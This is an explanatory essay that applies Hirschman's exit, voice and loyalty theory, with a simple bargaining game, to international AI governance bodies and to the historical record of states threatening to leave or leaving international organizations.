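# Exit and Voice in AI Governance: When States, Firms and Researchers Leave Shared Institutions and Build Their Own

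## What do exit and voice mean, and which AI institutions are at stake?

Exit and voice are the two basic ways people respond when an organization gets worse. The economist Albert O. Hirschman named them in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which examines what customers do when a firm's product declines and what members do when a club, party or state declines. People who choose exit leave, by buying elsewhere, resigning or emigrating. People who choose voice stay and try to reverse the decline by complaining, arguing, voting or protesting.

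Exit and voice apply to AI governance (the laws, treaties, technical standards and voluntary promises that steer how people build and use AI) because so much in the field is shared. Governments sit in the same forums and standards committees, and companies and ministries on every continent rent the same few American models. A dissatisfied member or customer can press for changes (voice) or leave and build its own alternative (exit). This choice matters for safety because a departure often adds another developer or rule-maker, and researchers disagree about whether that makes AI more or less dangerous.

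### Exit, voice and loyalty

Suppose a swimming club's water is getting murkier and its coaches keep quitting. One mother moves her daughter to the club across town. This is exit, and the committee learns only that it has lost a subscription. Another mother keeps paying, complains to the treasurer and stands for the committee at the annual meeting. This is voice, which takes longer and may fail but lets the committee know what is wrong. A father who swam at the club as a boy can't bring himself to leave, although he would have left any other club months ago. Hirschman called this kind of attachment loyalty. It delays exit, which gives voice time to work.

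The committee is more likely to take the complaining mother seriously if the club across town has space and costs about the same, because her threat to leave is then credible. If the nearest other pool is an hour's drive away, the committee can wait for her to give up. A member's outside option is what she would get by leaving, and much of the bargaining in AI governance depends on who has a good one.

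### Four forms of exit

In AI governance, exit means leaving or refusing to join a shared institution, project or supplier, and relying on something else. It takes four forms, one of which is exit only in a loose sense.

The simplest form of exit is leaving, as when a state gives notice that it is withdrawing from an organization or a company moves its work from one model provider to another. Programmers can also exit by forking a software project, which means continuing it independently from a copy of its code, under different leadership.

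Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a state or firm declined to join an institution or was unable to. Meta clearly declined when it decided in July 2025 not to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, because the EU had invited it to sign. China's absence from the Global Partnership on AI is harder to interpret. The partnership works through the OECD, an organization of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, and has 46 member countries plus the EU, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. A new member must adhere to the OECD's AI principles and win the consent of every existing member, including the United States. The membership list therefore doesn't show whether China chose to stay out or had no way in.

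Partial exit means building or joining an alternative institution while remaining in the old one. In July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese project with its headquarters in Shanghai (Magliveras 2026). The signatories include Brazil and Serbia, which are in the Global Partnership, and Kenya, which belongs to a network of government testing institutes alongside the United States. WAICO is a parallel institution, a new body that does part of the work of existing ones for a different membership.

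Cut-off is exit only in a loose sense, because the supplier, or the supplier's government, ends access, whereas Hirschman's customers choose to leave. The usual means is an export control, a government rule that requires a license before a technology may go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Cut-off still matters here because the fear of it affects voluntary choices. A government that thinks it may lose access to foreign AI has a reason to build its own even while the foreign service is still good. That fear is one motive for sovereign AI, a government's effort to control some layers of the technology within its own jurisdiction.

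### The layers of the AI stack

The words "some layers" matter in that definition because an AI service rests on four layers, and an actor can leave one while depending entirely on the others.

A hospital that uses AI to draft discharge letters deals with an application, the top layer. Beneath it is a model, the trained system that produces the text. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and most users reach them only through the developer's own service, on the developer's terms. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and the developer cannot recall it. This is a large advantage for users worried about losing access, because a copy on the hospital's own server keeps working whatever the developer later decides.

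Most users rely on AI models that run in data centers owned by cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. The specialized chips in these data centers are the bottom layer and the hardest one to leave. In *Digital Disintegration*, the political economist Weymouth (2025) put Nvidia's share of data center processors at 92 percent and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the world's contract chipmaking at 65 percent. Both figures are from 2025 or a little earlier. Software also makes Nvidia hard to leave, because most AI developers write for CUDA, its proprietary programming interface, and CUDA programs do not run unchanged on a rival's chips.

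A country that trains its own language model on Nvidia chips in a Microsoft data center has exited at one of four layers. It is safe from a change in OpenAI's terms of service, but an American export control could still stop it.

### The institutions a member can leave or reform

The shared international arrangements for AI have little legal force, and none of them can order a company to stop training a model. A government that dislikes a commitment it cannot be held to can ignore it and stay, so exit saves little trouble but sends a strong signal.

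The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains the OECD AI principles, the first standard on AI that governments agreed among themselves. It has no legal force, but governments that adhere to it, OECD members or not, make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. Its five principles cover matters such as human rights, transparency and accountability. A revision in May 2024 added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. Members exercise voice in the OECD's Digital Policy Committee and its working party on AI, where revisions begin. The committee is due to give the OECD's governing council its next review by 2029.

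The Global Partnership on AI, which merged its work with the OECD's in July 2024, turns the principles into research and policy tools. It can't bind its members to anything beyond annual dues of 20,000 euros, but they have a formal voice through a plenary that meets twice a year to approve the work program and decide on applicants. Businesses, unions and civil society groups attend as observers, who may speak but not decide. Ministers also meet, and GPAI (2026), the co-chairs' statement from their February 2026 session in New Delhi, mostly lists what members want next, including live data on countries' computing capacity and more analysis of AI agents.

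That session took place alongside the latest AI summit. The summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The first was called the AI Safety Summit and the latest the AI Impact Summit. They have no charter or permanent secretariat, and each host sets the agenda. They produce non-binding declarations, and governments exercise voice by helping to draft the text and then by signing it or declining to. The United States and the United Kingdom attended the Paris summit in February 2025 but did not sign its declaration.

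The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) governs two newer UN bodies and limits them to civilian AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They write one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel cannot recommend policies. Governments influence it mainly by nominating candidates and voting on the list.

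The United States used that vote in February 2026. Its delegate demanded a recorded ballot and called the panel and its sister body a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed the experts anyway, by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay voting with the United States. The meeting record, the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), also shows that at the start of the same meeting the Assembly gave an American a five-year term in the UN's own inspection unit, without a vote. This is voice in a pure form, because the United States objected, lost and went on taking part in the organization.

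The Panel's sister body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, meets once a year for at most two days. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026), a notice from a digital policy project. The Dialogue cannot bind anyone, and voice in it means speaking and hoping that the two co-chairs include the point in their summary. More is at stake in the second meeting, due in New York in May 2027, because its co-chairs have to seek agreement among governments on priorities for AI governance. The result feeds into a review at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, so governments that want to reshape or end them can prepare for that session.

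The only treaty among these arrangements is the Framework Convention on AI of the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Its parties must keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address AI risks from private companies, though each party chooses its own legal means. The treaty excludes national defense, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories, including the United States, and one ratification, which the EU deposited in May 2026. The Dutch government's treaty database, under *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en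 de mensenrechten*, listed no other ratification through the end of June. Once the treaty is in force, its parties will exercise voice in a conference that can consider amendments and to which they must report. Until then, a signatory with doubts can hold off on ratifying and has no need to withdraw.

Technical standards for AI come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of two private international bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The standards are voluntary, but they can gain force when a law refers to them or a large buyer writes them into its contracts. The committee's members are national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China. Voice is unusually concrete here because each full member has one vote on a draft, whatever the size of its country's AI industry. But much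 of the influence comes earlier, from the engineers whom companies can afford to send to the drafting groups.

The last of the shared institutions at stake is the network of government AI testing institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator. The new name omits "safety", but the ten members are the same: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The network makes no binding rules. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the network's first joint guidance, completed in July 2026, which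 advises outside evaluators on matters such as choosing benchmarks and getting a model to show its full abilities. Members exercise voice largely by supplying drafts. The guidance builds on a document from the American standards agency NIST, and NIST (2026) has said openly that its testing center will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

### The infrastructure nobody votes on

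Much of the world depends on American chips, cloud services and models, so they are shared too, but they have no members or plenary meetings. Weymouth calls the firms that control them "digital warlords" because they decide who gets access to advanced AI and on what conditions. The label seems exaggerated for companies under American law, since Washington can use license requirements to restrict what Nvidia sells. But it does fit the position of foreign customers, who have no say in the companies' decisions or the government's.

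Such a customer can negotiate its contract or complain through diplomatic channels to the supplier's government. A large buyer can bargain over price, data protection or notice before a service ends, and some governments can offer more than money. Weymouth describes firms granting access to advanced systems in return for cheap energy or investment in data centers. A diplomatic complaint has little legal backing, because export controls on chips fall largely outside World Trade Organization rules or under their national security exception. Its force therefore depends mostly on the customer's alternatives, and few customers have had good alternatives for chips, where one company supplies around nine-tenths of the market.

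## When does the theory predict that members leave, and when that they speak up?

Hirschman's theory grew out of his study of development projects for the World Bank in the 1960s. He noticed that Nigeria's state-owned railway ran badly even though trucks were taking its freight, including peanuts bound for ports some 800 miles away. He came to think that competition from the trucks contributed to the railway's poor performance, whereas standard economics predicted that it would force the railway to improve.

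The railway could draw on the public treasury, so its managers did not panic when customers left. The shippers who switched to trucks were also the ones who would otherwise have complained most loudly to the government, and those complaints might have forced the railway to change.

### Why the most demanding members often leave first

Hirschman called this kind of organization a lazy monopoly. It has a few competitors, which help it by taking away its most troublesome customers. Similarly, Latin American governments had long encouraged their opponents to go abroad, and Hirschman described the region's generous right of asylum as almost a "conspiracy in restraint of voice".

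When a price goes up, the first customers to leave are those who valued the product least. Hirschman argued that when quality falls, the first to leave can be those who valued it most. Suppose a free public school gets worse, and a good private school nearby charges $3,000 a year. A family that would pay $5,000 a year to escape the decline leaves, while one that would pay only $500 stays. The public school loses the parents who would have argued hardest at the next meeting, so its next decline will meet less resistance.

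This result depends on the alternative being better and more expensive. If the only other school is worse but closer to home, the demanding family has no better option, so it stays and speaks up, while the less demanding one may leave. This matters for AI governance because a government unhappy with shared rules might leave for a stricter group or a looser one.

### Threats, loyalty and entry costs

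When members can easily leave, they are less willing to speak up, but their complaints carry more weight, as at the swimming club. Voice works best when exit is possible but unattractive enough that people try voice first. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) later applied the theory to countries, whose citizens can emigrate and whose wealthy can move their capital abroad.

Loyalty helps produce this favorable balance by delaying exit. Hirschman thought loyalty was most useful where a close substitute was available, because without loyalty everyone would leave at the first disappointment.

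A high entry fee or a hard initiation also keeps members from leaving. People who went through either don't like to admit that the club is getting worse, so they start complaining late. Once they can no longer deny the decline, Hirschman expected them to fight harder than other members, because they want what they paid or suffered for. But if a gang or a totalitarian party heavily punishes people who leave, its members are afraid even to threaten exit, and their voice loses its force.

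### East Germany in 1989

For most of its forty years, East Germany seemed to confirm that voice falls as exit rises. Discontented people fled to West Germany, or the regime expelled them there, and organized opposition stayed weaker than in Poland. Hirschman (1993) returned to the theory because in 1989 emigration and mass protest grew at the same time and together brought down the regime.

The change began in May, when Hungary opened its border with Austria and gave East Germans a way to leave. In Leipzig, people waiting for permission to emigrate gathered outside the Nikolaikirche, a church that held Monday meetings, and chanted "We want out!" On September 4, one person shouted back "I'm staying here". A week later a crowd was chanting "We're staying here", according to Hirschman's essay, quoted in the LessWrong post *Albert Hirschman on liberalism and nationalism*. The protests spread,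 and in November the government opened the Berlin Wall.

Leaving is usually a private act, but when thousands of people left at once, those who remained could see how many others were unhappy. People who wanted to reform their country were also alarmed to see it emptying. On Hirschman's account, exit led people who did not intend to leave to speak up.

In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) explain the same events through bargaining power. East Germans had been quiet because the Wall left them with no credible threat to leave, and they protested once they had one. This accounts for the timing, but the crowd's chant fits Hirschman's version better, since the protesters were announcing that they would not leave.

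Departures can probably help protest only up to a point. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that flight can encourage protest by revealing discontent, but can also weaken it by removing the friends and colleagues through whom people organize. East Germans also had an unusually good alternative in neighboring West Germany, which was richer, shared their language and treated them as citizens. Few members of any AI institution have an alternative that good.

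### Barry's objections and the replies

The political theorist Brian Barry made the most detailed early criticism of the book in *Review Article* (Barry, 1974). He objected that Hirschman had merged the decision to leave or stay with the decision to speak or keep quiet. A member can resign with an angry public letter, or stay and say nothing, which Barry called "silent non-exit". Hirschman's choice between exit and voice does not easily account for either.

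Barry also asked why anyone would use voice. If one parent's campaign improves a school, every family benefits, including those who did nothing, so each parent has a reason to let somebody else do the work. He called Hirschman's concept of loyalty an "ad hoc equation-filler" (quoted in *Taking Voice Seriously*, a recent defense of Hirschman), meaning that Hirschman could use it to explain almost any outcome.

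Birch (1975), in *Economic Models in Political Science*, called Barry's commentary valuable and agreed with him that the book was fashionable. Hirschman answered the point about free riding by arguing that people do not always find protest a burden, since some find taking part rewarding in itself. He also came to accept that an important member's threat to exit can strengthen voice in more complicated ways than his seesaw allowed.

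Barry's distinction between silence and voice has lasted. A quarter of a century later, Dowding and colleagues (2000), in a review article also titled *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, found the results of research on the theory somewhat disappointing. They blamed the theory's apparent simplicity and wanted researchers to separate different kinds of exit, voice and loyalty before testing how they relate. Keith Dowding and Peter John later did this in a five-year panel study of British citizens. According to Simmons, in *Book Review*, their study separates private complaints from collective action and treats loyalty as a kind of investment in a community. This makes loyalty measurable, which partly answers Barry's charge.

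### The theory as a game

Clark and colleagues turned the theory into a game between a citizen and a government. It works for any member and institution. Before the game starts, the institution has taken something from the member, and the value of this benefit is set at 1. Three other numbers matter:

- E is what the member gets by leaving, compared with staying and accepting the loss, which counts as 0.
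- c is the cost of using voice, and is always above 0.
- L is what keeping the member is worth to the institution, and is also above 0.

The member moves first in the game and can leave, stay silent or speak up. Clark and colleagues call staying silent "loyalty", but in their model it has nothing to do with attachment. If the member speaks up, the institution either gives the benefit back or ignores the complaint. If it ignores the complaint, the member then leaves or stays.

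| Outcome | Member gets | Institution gets |
|---|---|---|
| Member leaves at once | E | 1 |
| Member stays silent | 0 | 1 + L |
| Member speaks up, institution gives the benefit back | 1 − c | L |
| Member speaks up, institution ignores it, member leaves | E − c | 1 |
| Member speaks up, institution ignores it, member stays | −c | 1 + L |

One solves such a game by starting from the last decision and working backward. A member whose complaint has failed gets E − c if she leaves and −c if she stays. She loses c either way, so she leaves only if E is above 0.

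The institution can work this out too. If E is 0 or less, it knows the member will stay even if ignored, so it ignores her, because that yields 1 + L and giving way yields only L. If E is above 0, it knows she will leave if ignored, so ignoring her yields 1 and giving way yields L. It then gives way only if L is above 1, meaning it values the member more than what it took. Clark and colleagues call such an institution dependent, and one with L of 1 or less autonomous.

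The member now knows what a complaint would achieve. If it would fail, speaking up only adds c to her losses, so she leaves at once or keeps quiet. If it would succeed, she gets 1 − c by speaking up and E by leaving, so she speaks up if 1 − c is greater than E. (Clark and colleagues assume she also speaks up in a tie.) Successful voice therefore needs E above 0, L above 1, and 1 − c above E.

### Four worked cases

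Suppose a network of governments tests AI models together, and its leading members stop giving one smaller state early access to test results. The access was worth 1 to the state, and withholding it is worth 1 to the network, perhaps because it reduces leaks. The state could leave and test models alone or with others.

| Case | E | L | c | Network's response to a complaint | State's best move | State gets | Network gets |
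|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | Restores access | Speak up | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Ignores it | Leave | 0.3 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 0.2 | Ignores it | Stay silent | 0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Restores access | Leave | 0.7 | 1 |

In case 1, voice succeeds. The network gets 1.5 if it keeps the state and 1 if it keeps the benefit but loses the state, so it restores access. The state gets 0.8 by complaining, compared with 0.3 by leaving.

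Case 2 changes only L. The state is now worth 0.6 to the network, less than the benefit, so a complaint would fail. If the state complained and then left, it would end up with 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so it leaves straight away without complaining.

In case 3 the network needs the state as much as in case 1, but the state has no good alternative. It would be 0.4 worse off if it left. The network knows this and would ignore a complaint, so the state stays silent even though it is dissatisfied.

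In Case 4, the network would have given way if the state had complained, but complaining lowers the state's payoff by c = 0.5. The state therefore leaves, because it gets 0.7 by leaving and only 0.5 by staying to argue. The two sides together end up with 1.7, when successful voice would have given them 2.0. If the network had made complaining easier, say with c = 0.2, the state would have spoken up and stayed.

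Cases 2 and 4 look the same from outside because in both a state leaves without much argument. Clark and colleagues conclude that, in general, a departure shows that the member had a credible alternative but not whether the institution needed that member.

Real members also complain loudly, fail and then leave. This never happens in these cases because everybody knows the numbers, but it can happen if the state misjudges the network. A state that is in case 2 but believes it is in case 1 will complain, discover its mistake and leave with 0.1.

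Clark and colleagues also study a longer version of the model in which the institution first decides whether to take the benefit. If a member can credibly threaten to leave, a dependent institution does not take the benefit, because it would have to either return it or lose the member. The most powerful members so never need to complain. Clark and colleagues illustrate this with the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family reported in the late 1990s to control 40 percent of the country's stock market, whose motto means "To be, not to be seen". Counting objections in meeting records is therefore a poor way to find out who has influence in AI governance.

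### Can voice work without the threat of exit?

Clark and colleagues say that Hirschman had the logic backward when he wrote that people decide whether to leave based on how well voice might work. In their game, voice works only because the member might leave. The charge is a little harsh, since Hirschman also wrote that the threat of exit strengthens voice. But the two accounts do differ on members with nowhere else to go. Hirschman thought these members could be unusually influential because they have the strongest reason to organize, while in the game they have no influence.

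*Taking Voice Seriously* defends Hirschman on this point, arguing that people who cannot escape a problem individually are more likely to act together. The article borrows the example of a dictator who wonders whether he can raise the price of water fivefold. Nobody can stop drinking water, so a steep increase could set off a revolt. A cautious ruler would raise the price in steps and stop at the first signs of protest, well before anyone could overthrow him. Voice works here by giving the ruler information he lacked.

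The article concludes that institutions respond best when exit is either very easy or nearly impossible. In between, members' alternatives are good enough that they avoid the effort of organizing, but not good enough to make the institution fear that they will leave. If that is right, giving members slightly better alternatives could make an institution less responsive.

The two accounts differ because they make different assumptions. Clark and colleagues assume a fight over a fixed prize in which each side knows what the other will do. Their result seems most reliable for disputes over money, votes or access, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The information argument should matter more where an institution wants its members to do well but doesn't know what is hurting them, as may often be the case in technical work on AI testing.

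Evidence from online communities gives the information argument some support. In *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit*, Smith and Hill (2026) studied 316 discussion groups that had been through a public quarrel involving their volunteer moderators. For September 2020 to May 2022, they compared negative posts about moderators (voice) and the disappearance of active users (exit) with changes to each group's rules or moderators. Changes were more common in periods with more complaints. The link between changes and departures was weak, and the estimate sometimes changed sign when Smith and Hill defined an active user differently.

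The game roughly predicts a weak link between departures and reform, because a successful threat to leave never has to be carried out. The link between voice and reform is harder to explain. Moderators are unpaid and lose little when one user leaves, so many of them would count as autonomous in the game and should ignore complaints. But the study can't show whether complaints lead to reform, because an unpopular new rule may also cause complaints in the same month.

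### What the game leaves out

The game treats E as fixed, but in AI governance the alternative often doesn't exist yet. Suppose a new testing institute would be worth 0.9 to a state and would cost 1.2 to build. Before construction, E is −0.3 and a threat to leave is not credible. Once the state has spent the money and can't recover it, E rises to 0.9 and the threat becomes credible. A government might therefore start building mainly to be heard, while it stays a member. The game doesn't include this kind of partial exit. Building can also make a state want to leave when it only meant to gain influence. With an E of 0.9 and a c of 0.2, leaving is worth more than successful voice (0.8).

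Network effects are also missing. The value of a technical standard or a testing network depends on how many others use it. Suppose a rival network is worth −0.5 to a state that joins it alone, and each other state that joins adds 0.2. No state will join first. But if four states join together, each gets −0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.1, and a fifth would then get 0.3. The existing institution can therefore look stable for years and then lose many members quickly.

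Acting together also changes the institution's calculation. If a rule is worth 1 to the network and each of four unhappy states is worth 0.3, the network gains more by keeping the rule than it loses if one state leaves, but not if all four do, since together they are worth 1.2. Clark and colleagues deliberately do not address how such groups form, which was one of Barry's main concerns.

Loyalty in Hirschman's sense can be added by subtracting the pain of leaving from E. Some loyalty helps voice when the alternative is very good, but the same amount can make voice ineffective when the alternative is mediocre. In case 4, a loyalty of 0.3 reduces E from 0.7 to 0.4, so the state speaks up and wins. In case 1, a loyalty of 0.4 makes E negative, so the network can safely ignore the state.

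Finally, the game assumes that leaving ends the member's interest in the dispute. Hirschman pointed out that this is not true of public goods, such as good schools, which affect the whole community. A family that moves its children to a private school still lives among people educated at the public school. Similarly, a state that leaves an AI safety body would still be exposed to accidents abroad that the body might have prevented, so it has a reason to stay or to keep pressing for change from outside.

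### Five predictions

The theory and its critics suggest five predictions about AI governance.

1. Members with better outside options win more when they complain. The political scientist Phillip Lipscy has made outside options central to a theory of how international organizations change. If members with no alternative regularly win concessions, the information argument is closer to the truth than the game.

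2. A threat to leave works only on an institution that values the member more than the disputed benefit. The same threat should therefore succeed when it comes from a major funder or an indispensable supplier of expertise and fail when it comes from a member that the others can easily do without.

3. When complaining is slow, expensive or risky, members with good alternatives leave even institutions that would have given way. Cheaper voice should keep some of these members, but by itself it should do little for members who have nowhere to go.

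4. Where an institution's value depends on how many others use it, members rarely leave alone. They should tend to stay, leave in groups, or build an alternative while keeping their membership. A member that does leave alone should often come back.

5. The members who care most about quality or safety leave first when a better but more expensive alternative is available. When the only alternative is looser or cheaper, the members who care least leave first, and those who care most stay and argue.

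## What happens when states threaten to leave international organizations?

States have been leaving international organizations for more than a century, so their record is a good place to start testing the five predictions. In most disputes, a state complains, threatens to leave, and then stays.

### A century of exits

No central register records which states have left which organizations. The political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas compiled their own list, mainly from news reports and with help from the organizations' archives, and describe it in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026). They counted only formal organizations, meaning treaty-based bodies with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. They found 488 exits since 1914 across 534 such organizations and 198 countries. In about a fifth of these exits, the other members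 suspended a state, as the Arab League did with Syria in 2011. The other 387 were withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year.

The rate at which states leave international organizations has not risen in recent years, although there are now many more organizations to leave. Withdrawals cluster in periods of upheaval. Axis powers left the League of Nations in the late 1930s, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization and several other global bodies around 1950.

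Exits seem more common than they are partly because news coverage mixes threats with departures. By von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's count, states carry out about 10 percent of their threats to leave. The share may be higher for regional organizations, where Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) counted more than 120 threats and more than 50 exits since 1945. If a threat preceded every exit, members carried out about two threats in five, but the real share is probably lower because some states leave without warning.

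About half of the states that withdraw eventually return to the same organization.

### Who threatens, and what they can win

*Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025) builds on Hirschman and treats withdrawal as a hard bargaining move that states make after voice has failed. Outliers, whose preferences have moved away from those of the other members, are among the states especially likely to make it, because they are more often unhappy with decisions and less able to change them by voting or persuasion.

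The second is a state that is losing power relative to the others. Its bargaining position is about as good as it will ever be, so it has a reason to press its demands now, while a rising state can wait. In the game from the previous section, L (what the member is worth to the institution) is falling, and a threat that works today may fail in ten years. By the same reasoning, a government that expects its AI industry to fall behind would have a reason to demand changes to shared rules early.

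Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no systematic link between withdrawal and populism or nationalism, though other scholars dispute the finding on nationalism. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also find that after a state leaves, political risk firms are more likely to downgrade it, other states are less likely to sign treaties with it, and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council.

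In a 2023 article, the two scholars concluded that threats to withdraw achieve reform only under particular conditions. Some states would lose too much by leaving to make a credible threat, and even important states do not always get their way. A state that threatens too often also stops being believed. The threats on record therefore come mostly from states that had some reason to expect success, and an ordinary member that copied them would probably do worse.

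### The Postal Union and UNESCO

The Universal Postal Union, a UN agency, sets the rates that national postal services pay one another for delivering foreign mail. The first Trump administration complained that these rates let Chinese sellers ship small packages to American customers too cheaply, and in 2018 it announced that the United States would leave. As in most organizations, withdrawal required a waiting period. Before it ended, the administration negotiated lower costs for the United States, particularly in comparison with China, and canceled the withdrawal.

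The threat seems to have met the game's conditions. The United States could have tried to negotiate rates country by country, and its exit would have disrupted mail for many other members. China and a few other big exporters of small packages probably bore much of the cost of conceding.

The same tactic failed at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Each member has one vote there, and in the early 1980s the United States paid the largest share of the budget but often lost votes to countries sympathetic to the Soviet bloc. According to Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order*, Washington demanded a rule that decisions have the support of the major contributors. The other members refused, and the United States left at the end of 1984. An American official had predicted that the threat would speed up reform, but Lipscy dates serious reform to 1999, when a new director general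 took over.

The United States returned to UNESCO in 2003. It cited the organization's budget cuts and better hiring practices, but it also wanted international support for the Iraq war and the "war on terror". It left again in 2018, citing bias against Israel, and came back in 2023, partly so that China would not shape global standards in its absence. Before it came back, UNESCO's members had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI without an American vote. In 2025 the second Trump administration announced a third departure, which takes effect on December 31, 2026.

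The two cases support the prediction that a threat to leave works only if the institution values the member more than what the member is asking for. The United States wanted better prices from the Postal Union, but at UNESCO it wanted the majority to give up control of decisions, and the majority preferred to lose American funding.

### Whether organizations survive a departure

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, studied 532 organizations between 1909 and 2014, of which 136 died. They counted an organization as dead if it fell below three members, held no plenary meeting for ten years or dissolved its secretariat, unless another body took over its work. They estimated how a withdrawal in one year changes the risk that the organization dies in the next, controlling for the organization's size, region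 and purpose and for the two world wars.

Losing a founding member raised an organization's risk of death about fivefold, while an ordinary withdrawal, or several at once, made no clear difference. The fivefold estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.4 to about 20 times, and it rests on few cases, because a withdrawal preceded only 7 percent of the deaths. Sometimes the founder's exit was a symptom of decline. The United States and Brazil declined to renew their membership of the International Tin Council in 1982, when new technology had already cut demand for tin, and the council died in 1990.

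The result for rich members is harder to believe. The estimated risk of an organization's death fell almost to zero after one of its largest economies left, probably only because no organization in the sample died in the year after such an exit. Over the longer run, 44 of the 51 organizations that lost an economically powerful member survived and five died.

Some organizations that survived a withdrawal changed a good deal. When the United States left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 1996, the organization lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and restructured, and Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms. But Britain left in 2012, and eight more countries had followed by 2017. One withdrawal rarely leads to a series of others, but this is more likely when a powerful state leaves first.

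A departure can also make agreement easier for those who remain. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the World Health Organization's members might not have concluded their pandemic treaty if the United States had stayed in the negotiations. But without the United States, the treaty covers less of the world. An AI safety agreement reached without a leading AI power would have the same weakness, probably to a greater degree, since so few countries develop frontier models.

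### Lipscy's test: the IMF and the World Bank

Lipscy's theory explains why some institutions give way to dissatisfied members while others resist for decades. He compares institutions to firms. An institution with many competitors has to adjust or lose its members, while one without competitors can remain unfair and still matter. The amount of competition depends on the policy area.

Development aid is competitive because any state with money can give it, alone or through a new bank. Crisis lending, the IMF's job, is much harder to copy. In the Stanford News interview *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*, Lipscy said a rival to the IMF would need ample resources, access to sensitive information and a membership broad enough to provide political cover. Political cover matters because rescue loans come with unpopular conditions.

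It is hard to test whether outside options affect how quickly countries gain influence, because institutions usually differ in many ways at once. Lipscy's article *Explaining Institutional Change* therefore compares the IMF with the World Bank, which have the same members and internal rules. If outside options made no difference, a country with a growing economy should have gained influence in both at a similar pace.

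Japan is the clearest example. In 1980 it had the world's second-largest economy but ranked fifth in IMF voting power. It then campaigned at both the IMF and the World Bank for more votes, more Japanese staff and recognition of its ideas about development, and threatened to withhold money. It achieved its goals much faster at the World Bank. More generally, bargaining outcomes at the two institutions differed sharply, as the theory predicts.

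This is good evidence that members with better outside options win more when they complain. It also counts against the idea that trapped members are unusually influential, at least in disputes over votes. But a comparison of two institutions can't rule out every other explanation. States may care more about their votes in the IMF, in which case they would have resisted Japan whatever its alternatives were.

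Much of AI governance looks more like development aid than crisis lending, since any government with some money and a venue can host a rival summit. Joint testing of frontier models may be closer to the IMF's crisis lending, because it too depends on access to sensitive information.

### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

China went beyond threats. Dissatisfied with the existing development banks, it led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which opened in Beijing in January 2016. China also stayed in the World Bank and the IMF, so this was a partial exit, with the AIIB as a parallel institution. Lipscy thought the United States should welcome such banks and help shape them, because they gave China more influence without coercion.

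Whether the AIIB pushed the older institutions to reform is uncertain. IMF members agreed in 2010, before China proposed the bank, to changes that raised China's voting share. The US Congress took years to approve them, and they took effect in the same month that the AIIB opened, so the bank can at most have sped up Congress's approval. In 2018 the World Bank's members agreed to a capital increase that also raised China's share. That fits Lipscy's theory better, since the AIIB competes directly with the World Bank, but China's economy had grown so much that its share would probably have risen anyway.

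### The American list of 66

On January 7, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum directing federal agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies, the longest such list on record. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find only a handful of them on the list, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Most of the other entries outside the UN are forums, coalitions, funds and programs.

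The legal scholar Jean Galbraith, in Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026), also concludes that organizations and treaties are a minority of the entries. She calls the UN's framework convention on climate change, to which every other country belongs, the most significant. She adds that the memorandum is an instruction to begin withdrawing, not a formal act of withdrawal. For the 31 UN entries, it defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. The United States could not leave some of them in any other way, because bodies such as the UN University have no member states.

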